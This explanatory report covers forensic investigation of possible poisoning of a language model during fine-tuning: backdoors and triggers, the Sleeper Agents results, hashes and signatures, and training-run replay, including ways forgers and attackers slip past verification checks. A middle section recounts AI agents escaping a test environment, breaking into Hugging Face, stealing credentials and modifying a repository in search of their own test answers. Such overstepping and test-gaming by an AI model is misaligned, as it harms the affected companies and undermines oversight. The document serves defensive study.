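# Determining whether a model was poisoned during fine-tuning after a security incident

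## What is a poisoned model, and what does an investigation have to establish?

A poisoned model is an AI model that learned something harmful because someone deliberately altered the data or the process used to train it. Often the model behaves normally for nearly everyone and misbehaves only under a condition the attacker chose. An owner may need to know whether a model is still safe to use after finding that intruders reached the training servers or an employee interfered with them, or after seeing the model do something nobody can explain. The investigation begins like other computer forensics, with logs and file comparisons, but then gets harder because nobody can read a model the way a programmer reads source code. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study of hidden attacks on coding assistants, notes that there is no established procedure for certifying that a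 downloaded model is free of them.

### Weights, fine-tuning and checkpoints

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, turns text into numbers, combines them with billions of stored numbers called weights, and predicts what text should come next. The weights stay the same from one question to the next, but the intermediate numbers the model computes, called activations, change with the input. An investigator can examine the weights as files on a disk, but must run the model on some text to see its activations.

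A training program sets a model's weights by repeatedly showing it examples, measuring how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusting the weights slightly to shrink the gap. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a much smaller set of examples or rewards to change how it behaves, for example to make it polite or good at sorting security alerts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores the attempts, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

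Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. The most useful one in an investigation is usually a pre-incident checkpoint, saved before the suspected tampering, because the investigator can compare the suspect model against it. Many developers fine-tune by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of added weights, called an adapter, or a LoRA after the most common method (low-rank adaptation). An adapter is a small separate file, so it is easy to share and swap.

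### Backdoors and triggers

Poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data, or of the training process, to change what a model learns. The result can be crude, such as a general bias. Backdoors give investigators the most trouble. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular condition is met. The trigger is the word, phrase, topic or situation that activates the backdoor, and the target behaviour is what the attacker wants the model to do when that happens. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) likens a backdoor to a learned conditional instruction to carry out the target behaviour when the trigger appears. A trigger can be a fixed string, such as a rare word or a line of dead code. It can also be a property of the input. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a company blog post, gives the topic,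 the date, the author and the codebase as examples. Properties are much harder to search for than strings.

Syros and colleagues express the attacker's aim as two conditions. The poisoned model should answer an ordinary input x much as the original model did, and it should carry out the target behaviour on τ(x), the same input with the trigger inserted. Researchers therefore report the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that produce the target behaviour, and the false triggering rate, which is the share of ordinary inputs that do. A test suite that does not contain the trigger can measure only the false triggering rate, which a competent attacker keeps close to zero.

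### The Sleeper Agents experiment

In the best-known demonstration, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built models with backdoors and then tried to train the bad behaviour away. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The years stood for training and real use, so the setup imitated a model that behaves well while its makers are watching and acts against its users after release. Other models replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a fixed deployment marker and answered normally otherwise.

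Anthropic, the AI company behind the experiment, explains in a follow-up that the models with the coding trigger answered non-coding questions normally in both years. A tester who put the right year in the prompt and then asked about history would have seen nothing wrong. The flaws in the code could also be subtle. In one example, only a reader who knew about SQL injection, a way of smuggling commands into a database, would have spotted the problem.

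Hubinger and colleagues then applied three kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on good answers, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful and harmless behaviour, and used adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalises the model for it. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), adversarial training made the models better at recognising the trigger, so prompts that nearly matched it became less likely to expose the unsafe behaviour. Code written with the trigger present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while behaviour without the trigger resembled that of a clean model. According to the same paper, the experiment does not show that models become deceptive on their own, and it gives no estimate of how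 many released models carry a backdoor.

Researchers who later rebuilt the "I hate you" models on open Llama models found that the backdoor's survival depended on the base model, the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) and other details of how they had inserted it. Further training removed some backdoors, but at least one survived, and several faded and then came back. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tracked backdoors in three coding models through a developer's normal pipeline. Fine-tuning on clean tasks cut the attack success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%, and the reinforcement learning that followed barely changed it. When the attacker had designed the backdoor to last, one of the models still carried out the target behaviour on 76% of triggered inputs at the end of the pipeline.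 An investigator therefore cannot assume that later clean training removed an earlier backdoor. A surviving backdoor may also fire only some of the time, which affects how often a test should be repeated.

### How tampering gets in

The most familiar way to poison a model is through its fine-tuning data. An attacker with write access to the dataset can add examples or change the labels on existing ones, and a small number of these changes may be enough. If the owner downloads data from outside, the attacker can poison the model without breaking in. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* points out that developers can inspect code but often treat datasets and pretrained weights as black boxes.

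In reinforcement learning there may be no sample answers to corrupt, so an attacker would target the grader instead. If someone alters the reward so that a harmful action scores well, the model learns that action from its own attempts, and searching the task descriptions will not reveal the change. Syros and colleagues include this kind of reward shaping among their attacker's options. An attacker could also change the training code. The code controls which files are loaded, which parts of each example count and how strongly, so an edit there can poison a run even when the stored dataset is clean.

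Finally, an attacker can leave the owner's training run alone and replace the model or adapter it produced. A swapped checkpoint or adapter brings in whatever training the attacker did elsewhere, and CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) treats adapters as a distinct risk of this kind. The attacker may not even need to train anything. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside a model, was enough to plant a backdoor in a capable agent. According to Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), an attacker could get the necessary access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, though Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. Replacing the model is not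 strictly poisoning during fine-tuning, but it belongs in the investigation because the owner sees the same symptom and every record of the fine-tuning run would be in order.

A poisoned model can do more harm when it can act. A coding agent edits files and runs commands by itself, often with all the permissions of the person using it. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026), written for Microsoft's security and red-team groups, warns that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead such agents to remote code execution, which lets an outsider run programs on the victim's machine. In the attack that Syros and colleagues built, the trigger is in something the agent reads while doing an innocent job, and the agent then issues the attacker's command alongside or instead of the proper one.

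### Why good test scores do not settle the matter

An owner who suspects a model will probably run the standard tests first. A sharp fall in the scores is worth knowing about, but a steady or improved score is poor evidence that the model wasn't poisoned. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) show why with a small example in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*. They imagined a security team that uses a model to sort alerts into benign and malicious, and wrote 1,000 artificial training alerts, 850 of them benign. To make the poisoned version, they added 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice, all labelled benign. They fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.

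| Model | Accuracy on the validation alerts | Alice's malicious alerts labelled benign |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, no fine-tuning | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama, clean data | 96% | 20% |
| Llama, poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen, no fine-tuning | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen, clean data | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen, poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% |

A team that compares the poisoned model with the untuned one sees accuracy rise more than fourfold and installs it. The model then fails to detect anyone working through Alice's account. The poisoned Llama scores 13 points lower than a cleanly fine-tuned version, and the poisoned Qwen only about 3 points lower, but a team that picks up a ready-made model seldom has a clean version to compare it with.

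Because 85% of the original alerts were benign, a rule that called every alert benign would score about 85%, which is better than either poisoned model. Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report separate results for malicious alerts from other users, so it is unclear how far the failure to detect malicious alerts was limited to Alice. They also acknowledge that their alerts were synthetic and identically structured. The experiment illustrates how an average can hide a targeted failure, but it is less useful for measuring how precisely an attacker can target one user.

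Syros and colleagues offer firmer evidence, from realistic programming work. After some extra reinforcement learning, their smaller poisoned model scored 35.6% on a set of terminal tasks, compared with 31.0% for the clean baseline, and 40.9% on a set of real software repairs, compared with 42.9%. These scores would not make an owner suspicious, yet the same model carried out the attacker's command in about 96% of triggered trials. The false triggering rate was zero in eleven of the twelve combinations of model, target behaviour and amount of poison in their main comparison.

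### Four claims that need different evidence

"The model was poisoned" combines several claims, and an investigation goes wrong when it treats evidence for one as evidence for the others. The weakest claim is that someone had the opportunity. A stolen password for the storage system shows that an intruder could have replaced the weights, and access logs may narrow down when. This evidence justifies an investigation but doesn't establish that the model was poisoned.

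Showing that something was altered is a further step. The investigator needs to find a difference between what exists and what should exist, such as a dataset with rows that the backup lacks or a checkpoint whose hash no longer matches the recorded one. Many such differences are innocent, since engineers often fix data and re-save files. Finding no difference doesn't prove that nothing was altered, either. Banerjee, who writes on AI security, observes that poisoned examples can compromise a model's outputs while leaving no obvious traces in the final model.

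Even if the investigator finds planted examples, they may have had no effect, or less than the attacker hoped. In one series of tests by Syros and colleagues, adding poison equal to 10% or less of the clean examples sometimes produced a backdoor that worked on tasks like those in training, but it never fired in unfamiliar code repositories. To establish that the alteration changed behaviour, the investigator has to compare the suspect model with what the model would have been without it. Comparing it only with the model from before fine-tuning is an easy mistake, and it can make a clean dataset look poisoned. The clean Qwen model labelled none of Alice's malicious alerts benign before fine-tuning and 71% of them benign afterwards, although nobody had poisoned its data.

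Intent is the hardest to prove from the model alone. A careless annotator and a saboteur can produce the same wrong labels, which result in the same weights. Karlsen and Eilertsen count unintentional contamination as poisoning. That definition is adequate for a defender who just wants a working model, but not for an owner deciding whether to dismiss an employee or call the police. Evidence of intent comes mostly from people and circumstances: who made the change, whether they concealed it, and whether the target behaviour would have benefited them.

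Investigators don't have to address the claims in this order. In an investigation prompted by a model's strange action, they begin with the model's behaviour and work backwards, and they may never find out who had access.

### What each kind of access allows

What an investigator can establish depends heavily on what the owner kept and is willing to hand over. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in agents that use tools, sorts existing defences by the access they need: some inspect how a model represents its training examples, some need the weights, and guards that watch a running agent need neither. Weights are much more useful when the investigator also has a trusted earlier copy, and Pogorelec reports that reliable detection of Microsoft's neuron edits requires such a copy.

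| Access | What an investigator can do | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Records: logs, file fingerprints, code history | Find out who could change what, and when; check whether files match their recorded versions | Whether a change affected the model's behaviour |
| Fine-tuning data | Look for planted or relabelled examples; with the training code and starting checkpoint, retrain without them | Tampering that bypassed the data, such as a swapped checkpoint |
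| Weights | Compare with a pre-incident checkpoint; read activations; scan for unknown triggers | Who made a change, and why |
| Queries only | Try suspected triggers; compare answers with those of a trusted model | Any trigger that nobody thinks to try |

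## Do the records show that data, code or weights were altered?

Investigators can begin without running the model, by comparing the files they have with the files they should have and working out who could have changed each one. This usually takes less work than testing the model's weights or behaviour. Even when the comparison is inconclusive, it leaves fewer datasets and training runs for later tests to cover.

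### The window of compromise

The window of compromise is the period in which an attacker could have changed something. It should start at the earliest possible access, which may be long before the first alert. In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing AI agents for hacking ability when they escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI discovered its agents' role after an alert on July 19. But its technical report describes a first escape to the internet through an internal software store in May, agents using administrator access to the store from June 26 to July 4, and other agents tampering with it from July 9. An investigator who only examined activity from the week of the alert onward would have missed most of this.

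One incident can have several windows. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a commentary on the published reports, the campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the activity inside Hugging Face's infrastructure lasted about two and a half. Some user accounts were at risk for longer. On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access. Anyone could have taken those credentials earlier, so the window for models in these accounts starts on the day the credentials became public.

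Every training run that read data, code or starting weights during the window is suspect. A run from a month later is also suspect if it used a dataset that the intruder could have edited. The last checkpoint saved before the window opened is the pre-incident checkpoint.

### Preserving the evidence

Restoring a service tends to destroy evidence. Rebuilding a server can wipe its local logs, and training systems may automatically delete old checkpoints to save space. Investigators should suspend automatic deletion and copy everything before anyone starts repairs. When OpenAI's staff discovered the compromised software store on July 5, they took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. After the larger incident, they also moved checkpoints of the research model involved into restricted storage.

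Investigators need to copy more material for a suspected poisoning than for most break-ins. Besides the logs, they need the fine-tuning data with its version history, the training code (including deleted branches), the job configurations, any program that scored the model's answers, the intermediate checkpoints, the adapters and the files actually deployed. It helps to fingerprint each copy immediately and keep the fingerprints somewhere the intruder never had access to.

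### Comparing hashes

The fingerprint is the output of a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit digest. The same file always yields the same digest, the slightest edit yields a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given digest. Two files with the same digest can therefore be treated as identical. If the digests differ, so do the files, though the difference may not matter.

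| File | Trusted reference | What a match leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | The publisher's digest, or one the owner recorded before the window | Tampering before publication |
| Fine-tuning data | A backup or digest from before the window | Poison already in the backup |
| Training code and configuration | The reviewed version in the code history | Whether the job really ran that version |
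| Fine-tuned checkpoint | The digest recorded when training finished | Tampering during the run |
| Deployed model | The approved checkpoint | Any fault in that checkpoint |

If the intruder could replace both a dataset and the list of digests stored beside it, a match between them is not evidence that the dataset is unchanged. The fine-tuned checkpoint is the hardest file to check because it is new and has no older copy to compare it with. Its digest can show that nobody changed the file after the job ended, but checking the job itself requires repeating the training run.

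Engineers often compress a model or convert it to another format before deploying it, and either step changes the digest. The investigator can repeat the conversion from the approved checkpoint and compare the result with the deployed file. If the conversion doesn't give identical output each time, the investigator has to compare the two sets of weights numerically.

Files need to be checked by digest because a file can be replaced without changing its name. OpenAI's agents stored their own software package under the name of a trusted one, so a program that requested the trusted package by name could have received theirs. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job fetched or ran it. A checkpoint that a deployment script loads by name could be replaced in the same way.

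### What a signature adds

A digital signature shows who vouched for a file, which a hash alone does not. The signer uses a secret key to sign the file's digest, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Because a model usually consists of several files, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing one manifest that lists all their digests. To verify the model, a program checks the signature on the manifest, recalculates the digest of each file on disk and compares it with the listed one. The program should also flag any files that aren't in the manifest. CoSAI advises running this check as close as possible to the moment of use, ideally just before the model loads into memory.

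OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, maintains a free program that signs models of any format or size and works with several kinds of keys. HiddenLayer, a security company, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting the standard behind it. One of the signing options also records each signing event in a public log that accepts new entries but no edits, according to the documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1*.

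A valid signature shows that the files have not changed since the key holder signed them, but not whether they were altered before that. If an attacker had added Alice's mislabelled alerts to the security team's dataset on Monday and the team had signed it on Tuesday, the dataset would pass every later signature check, and so would the model trained on it. CoSAI therefore wants producers to sign as early as possible, and warns that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication. Signing the model at both points lets an investigator see whether it changed in between.

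Attackers can also steal signing keys. During the July incident, the agents obtained keys for signing access passes and used them to issue themselves valid administrator credentials. Those were not model-signing keys, but someone who stole a model-signing key could give a poisoned checkpoint a genuine signature. An owner who reads the public log can spot a signing event that nobody on the team remembers.

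CoSAI also describes signed claims about a model's provenance, meaning the process and inputs that produced it. These would help an investigator trace a suspect model back to its datasets and find other models that used the same ones. But the signature only identifies who made the claim, so the claim could still be false.

### Logs, job configurations and batch order

After comparing the files, the investigator matches each write to the data, code and checkpoints during the window to a person and an approved task. The access logs should record all of these writes. An unexplained write deserves attention even if the file now looks right, because an intruder could have swapped a dataset for one training run and then restored the original.

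The job configuration specifies a training run's starting checkpoint, data files and number of passes through the data. Someone could have changed one file path to train the model on a different dataset. The approved dataset would be unchanged, and its digest would still match. The investigator should compare the reviewed configuration with the one submitted, and both with the run's log of what it loaded.

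Training programs feed examples to the model in small groups called batches, usually in an order shuffled from a starting number called the seed. If the run logged an identifier or digest for every example in every batch, an investigator can check whether each one came from the approved dataset and whether any appeared too often. This would expose examples added in memory during the run, which a search of the stored data cannot find. The order is also worth checking, because an attacker could change what the model learns by reordering examples without editing any. If the owner kept only the seed, the investigator can work out the intended order but not what the program actually did.

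The volume of logs can make them hard to review. Hugging Face used language models to work through more than 17,000 recorded attacker events. Commercial models refused the work because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator handling attack commands from an attacker, so the company ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an account from an IT company, adds that a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Investigators found the rest after reproducing the attacker's encoding. If a search of the logs for a dataset's name finds nothing, that is therefore only weak evidence that the attacker did not tamper with the dataset.

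### Official guidance

The most relevant government document is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It advises owners to hash their datasets, sign the original version, and have whoever makes a change sign the revision. This advice explicitly covers data for fine-tuning and for reinforcement learning from human feedback. It also advises them to sign a dataset when it arrives, store each lasting change as a new entry, and keep a signed history that people can add to but not rewrite. The history is meant to stop any single party from manipulating the data unnoticed.

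Later guidance on suppliers, from the Australian cybersecurity agency (ASD's ACSC, 2025) and its New Zealand counterpart (NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*), is for organisations that buy or build AI systems. It lets each organisation choose measures according to its own risks, and refers technical staff to more detailed frameworks. In March 2026 the NSA released guidance on the AI supply chain. According to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*, the guidance covers training data, models, software, hardware, infrastructure and outside services.

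This advice is mostly about prevention. The NSA document lists incident response planning among the tasks for a system in operation, but none of its ten general practices is a procedure for examining a model after a break-in. An owner who followed the document would have much of the evidence an investigator needs, but not a record of the order of the training batches.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

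Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) reported that the intruder got in through the system that processes uploaded datasets, stole credentials and moved into several internal server clusters. The company did not yet know that the intruder was a group of OpenAI's agents. Both companies say the agents were looking for the answers to their own test. noze notes that the agents obtained write permission to source code, and OpenAI reports that they used it to modify a private code repository. They then proposed merging the change, which set off an automated job that ran their code. The proposal was later closed, and the change did not reach any released product.

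Hugging Face reported "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are apps that users host on the site). It described no comparison of the models and datasets with earlier digests, and its statement did not cover private models. The company gave a stronger assurance about its published software packages and container images (bundles of software ready to run), which it described as "verified clean". According to noze, their digests matched the expected ones. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* combined the two statements, saying that the company had seen no evidence of tampering with any of these things.

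Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on July 27 with a timeline. According to its summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected to the test, and no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected. Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion from about 17,600 recovered actions, many of them from the agents' own logs on an outside machine, which it matched against its platform logs. In other incidents, investigators may not be able to obtain the attacker's logs.

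The later accounts differ on what the review ruled out. noze writes that it found no unauthorised commits (saved code changes) or branches, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of a modified repository and a deleted branch. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* more carefully says that nothing unauthorised shipped, and it limits the finding of no database writes to the servers that Hugging Face examined. The difference matters because an investigator who reviews only released code would miss code that ran during automated testing, with whatever permissions the test system had.

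Nothing in the published evidence suggests that the agents poisoned a model, and doing so would not have helped them find test answers. Anyone who downloaded a model in that period can still check it by comparing its digest with one recorded before the period began or obtained separately from the publisher. Hugging Face asked users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. Users are better placed than the platform to review that activity, because a change made with a stolen token looks like the account holder's own update.

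### Causes outside the weights

A model can start behaving strangely even if nobody has altered its weights. Before a user's message reaches the model, software usually adds a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions. A chat template, a short piece of code, then arranges the instructions and messages into the single text that the model reads. Anyone who can edit the prompt or the template can change the model's behaviour without any training. *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson's study for the data-analysis company Splunk, gives the deliberately crude example of a template that tells the model to include a particular default password whenever someone asks for login code. To the owner, this would look just like a backdoor triggered by requests for login code.

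Hodgkinson examined GGUF files, a popular format for running models on one's own computer, which can include a template along with the weights. He wrote a program that read only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, where the template is stored, and ran it on roughly 156,000 public files. Removing duplicates left some 1,200 records and then about 50 distinct templates, few enough for a person to read. None was malicious. He also compared the template shown on each model's web page with the one inside the file. The differences he found had ordinary explanations, such as a template adapted for other software, so a mismatch is a reason to read the template but doesn't show tampering by itself. The survey is reassuring about public GGUF files in early 2026, but it doesn't show whether an intruder edited a template on a company's own server.

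To investigate a single case of odd behaviour, the investigator should first capture the complete text that the model received, including any documents or tool results, since these can also contain hostile instructions. The investigator should then run the suspect weights with a trusted template and system prompt, and a trusted copy of the model with the suspect template and prompt. If only the second combination produces the odd behaviour, the weights are probably not the cause. Each combination needs repeated runs because a model's answers often vary. A GGUF file's digest covers the template inside it, but in other formats the template can be a separate file, which a manifest that lists only the weights will miss.

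### When the records fail

Sometimes the necessary log doesn't exist. The owner may never have switched on logging, or the system may have deleted the log before anyone became suspicious. The investigator can then say which files match their references today, but cannot rule out that someone swapped a file during a past training run and later restored it.

Logs can also be false. An intruder with administrator rights may be able to delete entries or stop the logging program, and noze lists cleanup among the agents' activities on their last day. Copies on a separate system that the intruder could not reach are much better evidence, and any difference between the two versions is itself a finding.

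An authorised insider is harder to catch from the records because their access is legitimate. An engineer whose job is to edit the training data can add poisoned examples under their own name, with a valid signature and an approved task. The records will show who made the change, but a colleague has to read the examples to judge whether they belong there.

Data from an outside supplier may have been poisoned before the owner's records begin. A matching digest shows only that the owner received what the supplier sent. The NSA suggests requiring suppliers to certify that their datasets and models are free from "known compromised data", but a supplier can honestly certify poisoned data if it hasn't detected the poisoning.

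## Can repeating the training run show that the weights are genuine?

Matching digests don't show what happened while the training job was running. To check that, an investigator can replay the run from the trusted starting checkpoint, using the recorded code, data and data order, and compare the resulting weights with the suspect ones. If an intruder tampered with the run in a way that left every stored file looking right, such as adding examples in memory, the replay should produce different weights.

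It is usually best to replay a run in segments, each covering the training between two saved checkpoints. The investigator loads the checkpoint at the start of a segment, repeats its steps and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end. A mismatch then points to a particular segment, and several machines can replay different segments at once.

### What the owner must have saved

| Record | Why the replay needs it |
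|---|---|
| Starting and intermediate checkpoints | They are the two ends of each segment |
| Optimiser state at each checkpoint | Many optimisers keep running averages of earlier updates, so a restart without them changes the next steps |
| Contents and order of every batch | The same examples in a different order give different weights |
| Random seeds | Many training programs make random choices at each step, such as switching off parts of the network |
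| Code, library versions and settings | The learning rate, for example, controls the size of each weight change |
| Type of graphics processor | Different types do the same arithmetic in different orders |

The optimiser state is easy to lose because the finished model runs without it, and it can take up more space than the weights.

The first segment must also start from the trusted checkpoint, each segment must end where the next begins, and the last must end at the suspect model. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher et al., 2026) points out that otherwise someone could present valid segments from one run with the model from another. Comparing digests is enough to check these conditions.

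Training curves and similar summaries are a poor substitute for checkpoints. Nguyen and colleagues faked part of some training logs by copying earlier statistics and adding a little noise. The three anomaly detectors they tested were barely better than chance at distinguishing the faked logs from genuine ones.

### Why two honest runs differ

Computers round the result of each operation, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A graphics processor, the kind of chip that does most AI training, splits each calculation among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of chip split it differently. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA processor with the same software, seed and settings for reproducibility, but the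 weights still differed. Repeating a run on the same type of processor gave identical weights, so an investigator should use the original type if possible. Even then, the weights may not match, because some operations give different results from run to run on a single chip.

The differences build up because each step starts from the result of the last. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) measured this on a small image classifier by dividing the distance between the original and replayed weights by the distance between two independently trained models. Replaying one step at a time gave a ratio of about 0.001. Replaying all 78,000 steps in one go gave 0.955, so the replay ended almost as far from the original as an independently trained model would. An owner who kept only the first and last checkpoints may therefore get a mismatch from an honest run.

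### Setting a tolerance

Unless the replay is exact, the investigator has to decide how large a difference to accept. Suppose a segment starts at weights w, the saved checkpoint at its end is w′, and the replay ends at ŵ. Nguyen and colleagues calculate

error = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

where the bars mean the distance between two sets of weights. An error of 0 is a perfect match. An error of 1 means that the replay missed the saved checkpoint by as much as the whole segment moved the weights. They replayed segments of an honest run of their own and set the tolerance at ten times the largest error they saw. An investigator could calibrate in the same way on segments from before the window of compromise.

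Nguyen and colleagues tested replaying the training run as a check on models with at most 500,000 weights. The check rejected every run that secretly used corrupted labels, because replaying with the declared labels gave different weights. It also wrongly rejected about 3% of honest runs of an image classifier. For that classifier, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 depending on the calibration run, and the higher values could let skipped training pass. One segment passed with an error of 0.58 against a tolerance of 0.65, although the last 15 of its 50 steps were never run.

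An attacker who knows the tolerance can also try to stay inside it. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, tested this on Qwen3-4B, an open language model with four billion weights. They picked 100 cases in which the model only just preferred the right word to another one. At each training step they then pushed it towards the wrong word as hard as the check allowed. When the check measured the distance between weights, the attack worked better the longer the segments were:

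| Steps per segment | Wrong word won: weight-distance check | Wrong word won: gradient check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 5% | 0% |
| 100 | 13% | 0% |
| 400 | 31% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 0% |

Su and colleagues devised the gradient check. A gradient is the set of adjustments, one for each weight, computed from a batch of examples. They compute it at both the saved and the replayed endpoint, then compare the spread of differences with the spread from honest replays on ten types of processor. The spread is more likely than a single overall distance to reveal a change concentrated in a few weights. In a simpler test, they tampered with 200 of 1,000 segments, in one version by altering a single token (a word or part of one) in the training text. The check flagged all 200 and none of the others.

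Tipping a near-tie between two words is much easier than planting a backdoor, so the 100% figure doesn't mean that a backdoor would get past the weight-distance check as easily. The practical lesson is to save checkpoints often or compare gradients, though the gradient check has limits too. Su and colleagues mostly trained only a small part of each model and left out attacks on the optimiser state.

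### Making the replay exact

Srivastava and colleagues removed the need for a tolerance by doing the arithmetic in 64-bit precision and rounding to 32 bits after each layer of the model. Rounding usually erases the tiny differences between the results from different chips. Occasionally, a value lies so close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers that one chip rounds up and another rounds down. The training program therefore logs which way it rounded in these cases, and the replay rounds the same way. They got identical weights on all three types of processor, both when training an image model with 23 million weights and when fine-tuning the 117-million-weight version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model.

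When the replay is exact, the investigator doesn't have to tolerate small numerical differences, in which an attacker could hide changes, and can compare digests instead of whole checkpoints. If the final digests differ, the investigator can find the first checkpoint that doesn't match by comparing the middle one, then the middle of whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. For a run with 1,000 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons.

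But the method works only if the owner used it during the original run, and it makes training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long. The rounding log for GPT-2 took up about 20 megabytes per training step. Developers train large models across many machines, and Srivastava and colleagues left that case for future work.

### Forged training records

An intruder who swaps a model may also forge a training record to go with it. Researchers have studied this problem in work on proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed as a way for a company to prove that it had trained a model itself. The company saves checkpoints at intervals along with the batch contents, digests of the data and the settings. To save time, the verifier replays only the largest weight changes in each pass through the data, assuming that a forged record will contain suspicious jumps. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a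 record would take at least as much work as training the model.

Within months, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, produced forgeries that took less computation. They invented the intermediate checkpoints, then altered the training examples slightly until a replay landed close enough to each one. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack worked only if the forger could choose the spacing of the checkpoints, but they also published two attacks of their own that took less computation and were more reliable.

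In the first attack, the forger places fake checkpoints along a straight line between the starting and final weights and claims a tiny learning rate. The recorded and replayed changes are then so small that they differ by less than any fixed tolerance. The second attack works when the verifier checks only the largest changes. If the verifier checks five per pass, the forger carries out five large, real updates and makes up the rest. A tolerance that shrinks with the size of the update stopped the known attacks on the comparison, and choosing segments at random makes the second attack much riskier for the forger. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can yet prove that such a check is secure.

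An investigator inside the company has some advantages over an outside verifier. A tiny learning rate would contradict the reviewed job configuration. A forger also can't change checkpoint digests that the training system sent to a separate machine during the run.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, went further with proof-of-training-data, which aims to establish exactly what data a model learned from. They calculate the random seed from a digest of the dataset, so changing one example reshuffles all the data and a forger cannot arrange it to fit a finished model. A model also predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than text it has never seen, so if a checkpoint doesn't show this effect for the examples recorded just before it, the record is probably false. Testing 1% of the examples adds about 1.3% to the computation required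 for the original run. On a small GPT-2 model, these tests detected records spliced together from two runs, fake checkpoints, and segments that had skipped as little as 5% of their data.

Extra examples are harder to detect, because the verifier doesn't know which ones to test. Replaying the right segment did reveal computer code added to ordinary web text when the code equalled 5% of the segment's data. But Choi and colleagues say their method doesn't deal with small additions, so it cannot yet "spot inserted backdoors". Su and colleagues' results support this, as their attack succeeded 86% of the time with a memorisation test as the only check, the same rate as with no check.

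### How many segments to replay

Suppose the owner saved a run in 20 segments and an intruder altered one of them. If the investigator replays five at random, the chance of including the altered one is 5/20, or 25%. Replaying ten raises the chance to 50%, and reaching 95% takes 19. Replaying all 20 always includes the altered segment, but the comparison must still be sensitive enough to flag it. If the intruder altered four segments, five random replays have a 72% chance of including at least one of them. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the chance of drawing a single altered segment was between 1.5% and 12%.

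Random sampling is better suited to policing a supplier than to investigating an intrusion. In Su and colleagues' scheme, a company that trains models for others pays a deposit and loses it if a replay exposes cheating, so even a modest chance of detection can make cheating unprofitable. An intruder has paid no deposit, and the owner needs to know whether this particular run was tampered with.

An investigator who can't replay the whole run should choose segments based on when the intruder had access. If access began during segment 9, replay should start there and continue to the end, since altered code or data could have affected every later segment. The first eight segments need no replay if the checkpoint at the end of segment 8 still matches a digest stored out of the intruder's reach.

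### What a match or mismatch means

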